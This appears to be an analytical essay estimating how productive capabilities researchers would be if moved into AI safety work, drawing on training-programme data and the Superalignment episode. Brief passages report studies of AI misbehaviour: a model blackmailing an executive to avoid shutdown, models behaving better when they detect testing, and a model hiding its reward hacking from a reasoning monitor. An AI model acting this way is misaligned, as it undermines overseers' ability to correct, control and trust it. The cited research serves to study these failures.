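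The pivot measure can also overstate how far a researcher has moved, because publication databases treat each year's edition of a conference as a separate journal. Someone who cites the 2022 edition in one paper and the 2025 edition in the next appears to have changed subject while doing the same work. Hill and colleagues suspect this is why three small branches of computer science, including distributed computing, show no penalty, although the larger branches show the usual one. Because of this error, computing pivot sizes for AI researchers is not enough to estimate their expected loss in research quality.

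The distance therefore has to be a guess. Scientists' average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7 when they enter a new field, where science is divided into 22 very broad fields. Capabilities and safety research would both fall within computing, so most moves between them should be no larger than about 0.7, though some specialties are much closer to safety than others.

Citations are only a proxy for safety value, but the penalty also appears when people outside the author's field judge the work. Later patents were 43% less likely to draw on papers with the largest pivots than on those with the smallest, and investors placed less value on patents far from the inventor's earlier work. These measures reflect how useful an idea is for making money, not for preventing harm.

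The most serious gap is that the study follows papers rather than people, so it cannot show how good a scientist's work becomes five years after a move. Hill and colleagues leave open how longer-run shifts turn out. They did repeat the analysis with each author's entire earlier output instead of the last three years, and the penalty remained, but that version still mixes people who have just arrived with people who arrived long ago.

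### A range for p

We can use the within-person figures as a starting estimate of p, the lasting proficiency of researchers who stay in safety, if the differences in ability and commitment between capabilities researchers and existing safety researchers roughly cancel out.

The harshest comparison is between a person's most distant work and their closest. With an average hit rate of 5%, the most distant papers have a rate of 5 − 1.8 = 3.2% and the closest 5 + 2.1 = 7.1%, a ratio of 0.45. But researchers already in a field do not spend all their time on work that closely resembles their last paper, especially in a field that changes as fast as safety. The ratio of the most distant work to a person's average work is 3.2 / 5, or 0.64.

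Neither figure fits a moderate move. For papers published in 2010, the within-person line starts at a hit rate of 10.3% for no pivot and falls by 5.3 points for a full one. Raising the pivot size from 0.5 to 0.7, as in a typical change of broad field, lowers the rate from 7.65% to 6.59%, a ratio of 0.86. (These rates are above 5%, presumably because this calculation counts a paper once for each author and successful papers have more authors.)

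Two adjustments then raise the ratios. The first takes a quarter off the loss, because that much may reflect reputation rather than quality. The second halves what is left, on the assumption that half of the loss disappears with experience. The temporary part is already counted in a, the factor for learning so far, so including it in p would count it twice. Nobody has measured how much of the loss is temporary. Judging by the physicists and the PhD students, the share could be larger than half, but neither group includes people who failed early.

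| Comparison | Ratio of hit rates | Without reputation | If half the rest is temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most distant work with closest | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Most distant work with average | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Typical change of field | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A reasonable range for p is therefore 0.45 to 1, with 0.8 as a middle value. It would be 0.45 if researchers made a very large move and never recovered, and 1 if they recovered completely. The middle value is a little lower than most of the last column because the penalty has grown since the period the study covers, and because high-pivot work is less likely to be published.

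These figures apply to a capabilities researcher chosen at random. Multiplying 0.8 by the midpoints of the selection effects estimated earlier gives a p of about 0.92 for people who switch by choice, 0.64 for people reassigned by their company, and 0.84 for people who enter the field during a pause. The figure for reassigned staff could easily be too high, because the scientists in the retraction study, who also had not planned to move, lost more than the ordinary penalty predicts.

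## How long newcomers take to reach the frontier

The formula's factor a is how quickly newcomers approach their lasting level of output, and it depends partly on how much they have to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones has argued that this burden of knowledge keeps growing in most fields.

### The burden of knowledge

The argument is that people must learn enough of a field to see what is missing before they can add to it, so each generation has more to learn as knowledge accumulates. People can respond by studying for longer, which delays their first discovery and leaves fewer years for later ones, or by learning a narrower part of the field.

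A narrow specialist needs colleagues who understand the rest of a problem, so research shifts from individuals to teams. Changing field also becomes harder, because a specialist who moves has a lot to learn and leaves behind the colleagues who knew what they didn't. An AI researcher who has spent five years making training run faster on thousands of chips may be in this position.

In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones looked for the delay among Nobel Prize winners and noted inventors. The age at which they made their great achievements rose by about six years over the twentieth century. An ageing population could have caused some of this rise, but Jones found that people had also become much less productive when young. They began producing major ideas about eight years later than their predecessors and did not make up for the lost output later in life.

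These figures are for exceptional people starting their first careers. A capabilities researcher already knows mathematics, programming and machine learning, and has to learn only what is specific to safety. The burden of knowledge is therefore a reason to expect a delay, but it doesn't show how long it would be.

### When new theories replace old knowledge

The main objection is that new knowledge can replace old knowledge instead of adding to it. Before Copernicus, astronomers had to master an elaborate system of circles moving on circles to predict the planets' positions. Their successors could improve on the new model of the solar system without learning most of the old one.

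In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) found evidence for this in the ages at which 525 Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work. The average age was higher after 1985 than before 1905, by 7 years in medicine, 10 in chemistry and 13 in physics. In physics, though, the share of prize-winning work done by age 40 first rose, peaking at an estimated 78% in 1934, then fell to 19% by 2000.

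The peak came shortly after physicists developed quantum mechanics. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew little about classical electromagnetism. Two years later he developed matrix mechanics, an early form of quantum theory.

This is partly because more of the prize-winning work was theoretical, and theorists made their discoveries about four years earlier than experimenters. But the same rise and fall appears within each group. Physicists also began to cite more recent papers, even when Jones and Weinberg compared each physicist's citations only with those in his or her own earlier work. That suggests older knowledge had become less useful to everyone, although the study does not establish what caused the change.

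The objection has limits, because people who replace a theory usually have to know it well enough to see its flaws, and much old knowledge remains useful, as Newton's mechanics does. In physics, the advantage of youth also faded within a few decades. Still, a field can be quick to enter while its main ideas are new.

### Which case safety research resembles

Safety research is a young, small field, so a good machine learning researcher can probably read the main papers on one safety topic within a few weeks. Experienced safety researchers also lose part of their lead as methods change. ARENA, which runs a five-week course in London on machine learning for safety work, warns that leading techniques can become obsolete within months.

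But physicists in the 1920s had a new theory they could use to decide which calculations to do, and safety researchers have nothing like it. The field has few textbooks, and its members disagree about what would count as solving the problem. A model that behaves well in a test may behave well in general, or only when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers learn how to design experiments that distinguish these cases mostly from failed attempts, which few of them publish. ARENA reports that participants repeatedly named shared lunches and dinners as the place where they learnt most about the wider field. Some of that talk was presumably about jobs, but the report is consistent with much of the field's knowledge being unwritten.

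So newcomers can probably learn the techniques of safety research quickly, but take much longer to learn which questions are worth asking.

### What the training programmes have recorded

ARENA's course gives the best idea of how long the basic techniques take to learn. It ran for five weeks, from 25 May to 26 June 2026. An optional week on neural networks was followed by a week each on the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning, the evaluation of models, and projects. The 26 people who finished estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. Their ratings of their own skill rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10 in evaluating models, and from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that the basic techniques take months at most to learn.

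The course does not aim to produce papers. Its figures also are not evidence that it gets people hired, because all six participants with confirmed safety jobs by the end had received their offers before it began.

MATS, the training programme whose alumni figures helped to set the range for s, has better data on research output. Its fellows work with a mentor for 12 weeks, and some stay for an extension in which they write up their findings. The table combines cohort figures from MATS's May 2026 analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?* MATS gives the time available to publish only for cohorts 6 and 9, so the other times assume two cohorts a year.

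| Cohort | Approximate time to publish | Fellows | Share with at least one publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 months | 87 | 14% |
| 8 | 1 year | 96 | 59% |
| 7 | 18 months | 73 | 77% |
| 6 | 2 years | 75 | 76% |
| 5 | 2.5 years | 51 | 65% |

If the cohorts are similar, most fellows who ever publish first do so between six months and a year after starting. The share who have published then levels off at around 73%, the average for cohorts 5 to 7. In those three cohorts, 84% of the fellows who seem to have stayed for the extension published, against 62% of the others. The extension fellows had more support, but they had also passed another round of selection. In spring 2024, for example, MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants for the extension, based on mentors' endorsements, funding and research plans.

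The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and aims for a public output such as a paper. In its autumn 2026 call for applicants, Anthropic reported that more than 200 people had taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% had published work from their fellowship. In an earlier call, which closed in January 2026, it reported that over 80% had produced papers. The later figure may be lower because the newest fellows had not had time to finish, or because results weakened as the programme grew. The two calls may also have counted different things, since a fellow can write a paper without publishing it.

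Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows joined the company to work on safety full-time, and MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. These shares show that employers valued the participants, but they don't measure how much the programmes taught them, since four months of joint research also gives an employer a long time to assess a candidate.

### Selection and the difference from experienced researchers

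The programmes turn away nearly everyone who applies. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to MATS (2026). ARENA had 571 applications for a course that 27 people started. The rejected applicants would probably have taken longer to produce a paper, and some might never have produced one.

Even so, the programmes cannot predict very well who will do well. In three MATS cohorts, application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of their fellows. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards. Because most weak programmers had already been rejected, this suggests only that, among people who already code well, being even better at it does not make someone a good safety researcher much sooner. A company that picked its best engineers for transfer might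 therefore get less safety research than it expected.

Surveys add further selection bias, because successful people are more likely to reply. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, about 36% of respondents from cohort 8, then the newest, already reported a publication. The tracker shows only 14% for cohort 9 at what was probably a similar or later stage. The two may define a publication differently, but the tracker is safer to rely on.

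Capabilities researchers could be faster or slower than these participants, many of whom are near the start of their careers or come from other subjects. Anthropic does not require a doctorate, published papers or any experience of machine learning. ARENA's latest group included people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and only four of the 26 had worked as software engineers for more than a year. A capabilities researcher could skip perhaps half of ARENA's course, but that would save only about five weeks if the whole course takes 9.6 weeks to learn alone. Experience of running large experiments may save considerably more time, depending on which skills transfer.

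When MATS scores applicants' research skills, it also discounts experience from other areas, multiplying the score by 1 for experience that matches the work directly, 0.85 for experience in an adjacent area and 0.60 for distant experience. Most capabilities researchers would presumably count as adjacent. These multipliers are judgements by people who run a safety programme, and MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* questions them.

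On the other hand, programme participants have advantages that reassigned staff may lack, such as a mentor and months of full-time work with few other duties. Many also have earlier experience in safety. Eight of ARENA's 26 finishers had already worked or done research in the field, and ARENA lists MATS among the places its alumni go next. For people who take both programmes, the MATS figures understate the time from first serious study to first paper.

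### From a first paper to an independent direction

In their first paper, newcomers usually answer a question that somebody else came up with. In the Anthropic programme, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it together with the mentor. The mentor has therefore already done much of the hardest part, which is coming up with a good question. While newcomers are at this stage, the field can produce only as many good projects as its experienced researchers can think up, however many newcomers join.

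No programme measures how long newcomers take to set their own research direction. MATS reports that about 10% of alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. So at least a few people set their own direction within several years, although some founders may have had their idea before they joined. But at the end of one earlier MATS cohort, more than 60% of participants still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment.

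Biomedical researchers wait much longer for independence. According to US National Institutes of Health figures cited in *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns*, the average age at which researchers with PhDs first won one of the agency's grants as lead scientist rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. The burden of knowledge may explain some of the rise, but so may competition for grants or committees' preference for applicants with long records. A safety team can let someone lead a project whenever it likes, so AI researchers should not have to wait as long.

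Senior capabilities researchers have already led projects, but they lack research taste in safety, the ability to pick questions and experiments worth doing. People develop it partly by choosing a question, working on it and finding out whether the answer mattered. If each attempt takes six months to a year, judging by the MATS publication dates, two or three attempts take one to three years. Two years is a reasonable guess for an experienced researcher, and someone who has only carried out other people's plans may need longer.

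### A path for a

The MATS figures give a first approximation of *a*. Dividing the share who had published by the 73% at which it levels off gives 0.19 after six months and 0.81 after a year. This measures only whether people had published, and their first papers are likely to be weaker than their later ones. In the middle comparison used to estimate *p*, the ratio of hit rates was 0.73 before any recovery and 0.87 after it, so early papers reach about 0.84 of the quality of later ones. Multiplying by 0.84 lowers the two values to 0.16 and 0.68.

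The six-month value is probably too low for capabilities researchers, because they have less machine learning to learn and papers appear months after the work is done. The one-year value is probably too high, because most established researchers produce more than one paper a year and the newcomer's mentor often supplied the research question.

| Time since the move | a | Plausible range | Basis |
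|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3 | 0.15–0.5 | MATS publication data, adjusted by judgement |
| 1 year | 0.6 | 0.4–0.8 | MATS publication data, adjusted by judgement |
| 3 years | 0.95 | 0.8–1 | Assumption |

The last row is based on a guess that most experienced researchers can set their own direction after about two years. All three rows are for newcomers who have a mentor. If more newcomers arrive at once than the available mentors can take on, those who have to teach themselves will probably be at the lower end of each range or below it.

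The average value of a over a period matters more than its value at the end. If a rises in a straight line between these points, it averages 0.15 over the first six months, 0.3 over the first year and about 0.62 over the first three years. Each newcomer who stays for three years loses about 14 months of output, at their lasting rate, to learning. That loss is small if the transfer is permanent, but a six-month pause would end before most newcomers had produced anything.

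## Which machine learning skills carry over to safety research

How much a newcomer has to learn depends on the kind of safety work. Some of it is ordinary engineering with a different goal, while some has little in common with training better models. The kinds also differ in how quickly anyone can tell whether a result is good.

### From production safeguards to theory

Machine learning skills carry over most directly to building safeguards for production systems. A company wants its model to refuse help with nerve agents without getting slower or refusing harmless chemistry questions. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that a model has to satisfy perhaps 100 such constraints, and that improving one can unexpectedly upset others. Anyone who has tuned a commercial model knows this problem. In interviews in late 2025, MATS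 found that companies fill these jobs largely from their own engineering staff, partly because nobody can learn the work outside a leading AI company.

These engineers may lack practice in thinking like an attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% but required about 24% more computing. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Within a week somebody had found a general way past the filters, and few other kinds of safety research get such clear results so quickly.

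Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves, and in red-teaming people try to make it misbehave. Someone who builds simulated offices to train models would need few new skills to build them for tests. Interpreting the results is harder. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models control of email at an invented company, where the models could discover that an executive who planned to shut them down was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. In a variant where the model first considered whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged to be a test. Measuring a blackmail rate takes hours, but nobody knows how well it predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

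Training methods have the same weakness. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Secret rule-breaking fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. A capabilities researcher could have run this training without much help. But the trained model's outputs also more often mentioned that it was being tested. This awareness by itself made the model behave better, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

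Knowledge of reinforcement learning is very useful in research on using one AI model to check another's work. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had a weaker model monitor a stronger one that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The monitor caught two common cheats 95% of the time when it could read the stronger model's written reasoning, and 60% of the time when it saw only the actions. When the team penalised the stronger model for reasoning about cheating, it continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. Researchers can score such experiments quickly if they know which runs involved cheating, but they won't know this when the work is too hard for people to check.

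Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs strong engineering and linear algebra, which many capabilities researchers have. But they lack a sense of when an explanation is true and not just plausible. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a Claude model writes rhyming verse and found that it had picked the rhyming word before starting the line. They tested this by suppressing the planned word, which made the model write a line with a different ending. Their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, however, and a partial account may leave out the part that matters for safety.

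Theory is furthest from capabilities work, and most capabilities researchers would have to learn the mathematics before they could contribute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) studies debates in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. In earlier versions, a dishonest debater could split a false claim into so many steps that its opponent could not find the flaw. The paper proves that under certain assumptions its new rules let an honest debater win with about as much computing as its opponent uses. Experts can check a proof like this in weeks, but it may take years to learn whether the assumptions hold for real models.

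The earlier range for p, 0.45 to 1, therefore covers quite different jobs. p should be near the top of the range for a capabilities researcher who moves to safeguards, evaluations or training methods, and near the bottom for one who moves to theory.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

The skills someone brings also depend on their role in a team. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), based on 31 interviews for MATS, divides safety researchers into three types. Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Connectors link experiments to theory and open new lines of research. Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but contribute most by managing people and projects. The types blur as people gain experience.

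| Kind of organisation | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations under 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations of 10–30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research, according to funders | Iterators | Connectors |

Universities also mainly wanted iterators, but valued connectors more than companies or small organisations did. Most small organisations had formed around one connector's idea and did not want a second connector. The company teams had a large backlog of experiments and needed people who could work in a very large codebase without getting overwhelmed.

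That is good news for redirection, because most capabilities researchers are probably iterators, and those who run research groups can work as amplifiers. As yams and colleagues reported, organisations often hired amplifiers who knew little about AI safety, but iterators from outside could need six months or more to learn the field. Hiring connectors from outside was nearly impossible, since people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing a lot of it.

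A large transfer would therefore add many people who can carry out a research plan (iterators) and few who can write one (connectors). According to MATS, organisations still preferred iterators in late 2025, but most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. Ryan Kidd of MATS described the same shift in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

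### Superalignment as a test

OpenAI made the most optimistic case for redirection in July 2023, when it announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), its announcement, called this "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and urged great machine learning experts to switch to it, saying they would be critical to solving it even if they had never worked on alignment. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a very large scale.

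In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner (2023) argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often with crude tricks and intuition. He expected alignment to progress the same way, which would make machine learning skills useful there. He then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team.

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, appeared after five months. It used a small model in place of human supervisors and a large one in place of a future superhuman system. The team trained GPT-4 on answers, many of which were wrong, from a model about as good as GPT-2. GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than the smaller model, when the training method let it keep its own answers where it was confident. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

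OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power. Two more papers co-written by its co-leader Jan Leike came out in June, one on a model that finds bugs in code and one on extracting millions of recognisable concepts from GPT-4. Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar research. The other co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, founded the company Safe Superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner, who had already left, started an investment fund.

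Ten months was too short to test the four-year goal, but the episode provides some evidence about individual newcomers. At least two of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors, Bowen Baker and Adrien Ecoffet, had recently worked on teaching AI to play Minecraft from videos. Baker went on to lead the 2025 study of monitoring, less than three years after the Minecraft paper. But both joined a well-staffed team with experienced alignment researchers, some of them from OpenAI's existing alignment group. The paper therefore shows that capabilities researchers can contribute quickly when they work with experienced alignment researchers, but not what a team of newcomers would do alone.

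### The case that talent does not transfer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that paying proven geniuses from other fields $5 million each would not produce great alignment work. He wrote that they may do great work only where results quickly show what is good, and that they chose fields where success is easy to see, perhaps over fields that mattered more. He also thought they probably lack the rare ability to notice the real difficulties unprompted. In his view, neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad, and a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He conceded that very talented people have better odds than a random person, especially if young, truly interested and well read in the subject.

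In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), independent alignment researcher John Wentworth explains how a field could end up this way. He imagines two newcomers. Alice works for months on a hard problem, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves. Bob picks an easier problem, produces something he can show to funders, and stays. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter. Wentworth adds that individuals also flinch from hard problems when they see no way to start, and make excuses afterwards.

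He thinks the people who do see a way to start have roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist, and that a doctorate in machine learning is no longer evidence of comparable ability. He would recruit physicists and keep them mostly apart from the current field so that it doesn't pull them towards easier topics.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, accepts part of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people drift towards tractable work, and that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures will not force them to solve it. But he expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems, and notes that in almost every field it is much easier to check an answer than to find one. Society has put very little effort into the problem so far, so the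 failures of a few people are weak evidence that others would fail.

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the team also responded to Yudkowsky's list. Most rejected the idea that people must come up with the arguments themselves to make progress, and one pointed out that no existing field works like that. The only comment on hiring geniuses was "Not sure (what have we tried?)". That is a fair objection, because nobody had tried the experiment at the time or has run a clean version since.

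Wentworth's essay also drew mixed reviews. One reviewer wrote that it gets the technical background of MATS participants wrong, and that much of what it criticises is sensible attention to solvable problems. Another found its account of flinching insightful but doubted that good research requires aiming directly at the hardest problem.

These views lead to different predictions about a large transfer. If OpenAI is right, newcomers would soon match incumbents, and their methods would keep working as models improved. If Wentworth is right, most newcomers would settle on easy problems and a few with unusual ability would do nearly all the useful work, so a company should care more about whom it moves than how many. If Yudkowsky is right, the number of papers would rise but the danger would barely change. He is nearly as pessimistic about the incumbents, though, and because q is a ratio between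 the two groups, it could be close to 1 even if both produced almost nothing and the transfer were worthless.

The record so far does not settle which view is right. In comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one reader judged that Christiano's predictions about AI had held up better than Yudkowsky's, though not by a huge margin. But those predictions mostly concern how AI develops, not who can do the research. Yudkowsky's point about feedback is the most convincing part of the sceptical case, because in nearly every kind of safety work described above, researchers can measure a result quickly but need longer to work out what it means. His claim that nobody can recognise good work goes too far, since the monitoring study found a specific failure that others can reproduce.

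### Four people who moved

Roger Grosse, a machine learning professor at the University of Toronto, has applied his expertise in training neural networks directly to safety research. In 2015, he and James Martens published a fast way to approximate the curvature of a neural network's error, which helps to train networks in fewer steps. At Anthropic in 2023, he and his colleagues used a method derived from it to estimate which training documents most influenced the answers of models with up to 52 billion parameters. The mathematics was much the same, but the aim was now to understand what a model had learned.

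Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, began warning publicly about catastrophic risk in 2023. He chaired an international report on AI safety, and in February 2025 he and his colleagues published a technical plan for a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. He took about two years to set out his own safety agenda, which fits the earlier guess for experienced people, although he spent much of that time on policy.

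John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment. He had already co-written an early paper on AI safety problems, as Ngo (2026) recounts in *What just happened?*. He left Anthropic after about six months and became chief scientist of the new company Thinking Machines Lab. His case mainly shows that even a committed volunteer may not stay.

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, joined OpenAI in 2022 and stayed for about two years. Within months he had designed a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets the model's maker recognise its text later. OpenAI built a prototype but did not release it while he was there. The problem suited his skills, but it concerned the misuse of text rather than the goals of AI systems. Because Aaronson was a theorist, his experience is only a rough guide to how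 capabilities researchers would do.

All four were famous before they moved, so they could choose their topics and attract excellent colleagues, which a reassigned engineer cannot do. Accounts of such moves also rarely include people who achieved little. The record of these four is evidence that researchers can do useful work within a year or two of moving, but it doesn't show how often they do.

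### Drift back towards capabilities

A newcomer can do excellent work that contributes little to safety. Some topics attract capabilities researchers because they advance capabilities as well as safety. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide written partly for such people, lists oversight, interpretability, evaluation and learning from feedback as areas where the two overlap. It mentions that alignment work can also improve capabilities and help to launch products. These benefits are reasonable to cite when recruiting people, but they also pull research towards work the company would have funded anyway.

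Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that this has already happened to the field. According to Ngo, Schulman justified WebGPT, a project that let a language model browse the web, partly by arguing that looking things up would make the model more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". Training with human feedback also had a large effect. People preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from an ordinary model more than 100 times its size.

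Researchers disagree about how much this sped up AI. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without human feedback, but Ngo finds that hard to believe. Ngo is critical of his former colleagues and relies heavily on memory, so his account of their motives deserves some caution, though the sequence of projects is well documented. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) goes further and argues that much well-meant alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

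Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured part of the problem in *Safetywashing*. They tested dozens of models on standard measures of ability and combined the results into one capabilities score, the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking by capability. If the two rankings are nearly the same, a lab can report progress in safety just by building a more capable model.

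Scores on many safety tests closely tracked capability, including those on a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores on tests of flattery and dangerous knowledge did not, and more capable models did worse on some of these. Where the correlation is strong, models would probably improve on the topic without dedicated safety researchers, so moving people to it adds little. The topic can still matter, because a model that understands instructions better may be safer.

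The problem remains. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that stronger models score better on several measures of alignment, including how well they follow their developers' written rules, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The improvement could come from alignment research, from the measures partly tracking ability, or from both. Ngo currently worries most about work on automating alignment research, which he considers extremely similar to making models better at capabilities research. Such work would also suit a reassigned capabilities team.

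### A range for r

The factor r compares newcomers with incumbents, who also drift away from useful safety work. Most of the people in Ngo's account were alignment researchers, and Wentworth's complaint is about the existing field. Suppose incumbents spend 60% of their time on work that bears on safety and would not have happened otherwise, and newcomers spend 42%. Then r is 0.42 / 0.60, or 0.7, even though fewer than half of the newcomers' hours count.

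No study has measured these shares, so the ranges below are judgements.

| Route | r | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Switching by choice | 0.8–1.0 | 0.9 |
| Reassignment within a company | 0.5–0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pause, with people free to choose their next job | 0.6–1.0 | 0.8 |

Volunteers who join an existing safety team mostly adopt its research plans, so they should drift only slightly more than their colleagues. Reassigned staff remain close to their old teams, and their managers still have products to launch. A pause would remove much of that pressure, but people who expect it to end would have reason to choose topics that keep their old skills current. The value for reassignment could fall below 0.5 if a company just relabelled existing work, and could approach 1 if experienced safety researchers chose the projects, as mentors do in the training programmes.

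## How many newcomers safety teams can supervise and absorb

The estimate of how fast newcomers learn assumes that each of them has a mentor. One or two people who join an established team can usually find one, but several hundred who arrive in the same month may not, because only experienced safety researchers can mentor them and most are busy with their own research.

### Absorptive capacity

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, starting from how individuals learn. For example, students who already knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, Lisp, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they better understood what programming concepts mean.

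A firm that does its own research in a field can make better use of discoveries made elsewhere. If it stops investing in a field that moves quickly, it may never catch up, because it no longer knows enough to notice which developments matter. An AI company that has neglected safety research for years may therefore misjudge how much safety research it needs and whom to put in charge of it.

A firm's absorptive capacity is also more than the sum of its employees' abilities. A few experts can follow an outside field and explain it to their colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to understand them and need to know who can help with which problem. Five safety researchers among 100 newcomers would therefore not make the whole group competent.

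Cohen and Levinthal see hiring as only a partial solution, because much of a researcher's usefulness comes from knowing the firm's own methods and needs, which people learn by working there. This gives reassigned researchers an advantage over outside hires. A capabilities researcher who moves to the same company's safety team already knows the company's code and whom to ask about it, and only has to learn about safety. Someone hired from a safety nonprofit already knows about safety but has to learn how the company works.

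In 1959, the economist Edith Penrose made a similar argument about absorbing new people. As Mahoney (2009) summarises it in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, a firm's present managers limit how many new ones it can take on at once, because they need time "even to greet, let alone to install and instruct" the newcomers. Once the newcomers have settled in, the managers have time for the next group, and some of the newcomers can help. This limits how fast a firm can grow, but not how large it can become.

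Data on firms support this. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 128,000 Dutch firms and found that those that grew quickly by hiring grew more slowly afterwards. An earlier study of Swedish firms found the same. Buying another firm also slowed hiring at first, but sped it up two to four years later. Purchases of moderately related firms helped most.

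A purchase brings in a whole team with its own managers, so the result supports moving capabilities teams together with their leaders and expecting a difficult first year or two. But the study counted employees and didn't measure the value of their work. A firm may also slow down after a burst of hiring because it has all the staff it needs.

### What safety organisations report

MATS, the training programme, has twice interviewed people across the field about hiring. For the first study, yams and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews in early 2024 with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They first tested a common claim that a lack of research leaders holds the field back, and found it only somewhat accurate. It applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, where skill at managing people still often mattered more than original ideas.

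A shortage of managers was more common. In the comments on the study, one of its authors wrote that many interviewees wanted about 50 more people to run experiments, ten to manage them, and one or two to supply new ideas. The author thought that each line of research could probably absorb more than 100 experimenters with enough managers and money, and that each manager makes room for five to ten experimenters. A commenter quoted Anthropic's interpretability team, which expected a lack of managers to limit its growth.

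The shortage seemed worse by the time of the second study, in late 2025. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that a lack of senior people who can supervise others is a major obstacle for technical organisations. Even when an organisation has money, each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers. Organisations therefore became extremely selective and hired people who could work alone from the start. They relied most on recommendations from trusted people who had worked with the candidate, because a bad hire would take up scarce supervision.

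Some larger, well-established organisations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount rules. MATS does not report how many organisations this affected or how many more people they could have taken. Still, this is the most encouraging finding for reassignment, because a company can change a headcount rule in a day but needs years to train an experienced supervisor.

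Both studies are collections of impressions. MATS chose the organisations and has a stake in the subject because it trains people for these jobs. One reader also pointed out a bias in asking existing organisations what they need, comparing it to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Their answers leave out people who would found new organisations and supervise staff there. The interviews are good evidence that supervision is scarce, but not of how many newcomers the field could take.

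### Applicants, places and mentors in 2026

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 804 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 reached the stage where mentors choose. Mentors tested or interviewed 519 of them and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of those and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Mentors therefore considered 50% more applicants good enough to rank than received offers.

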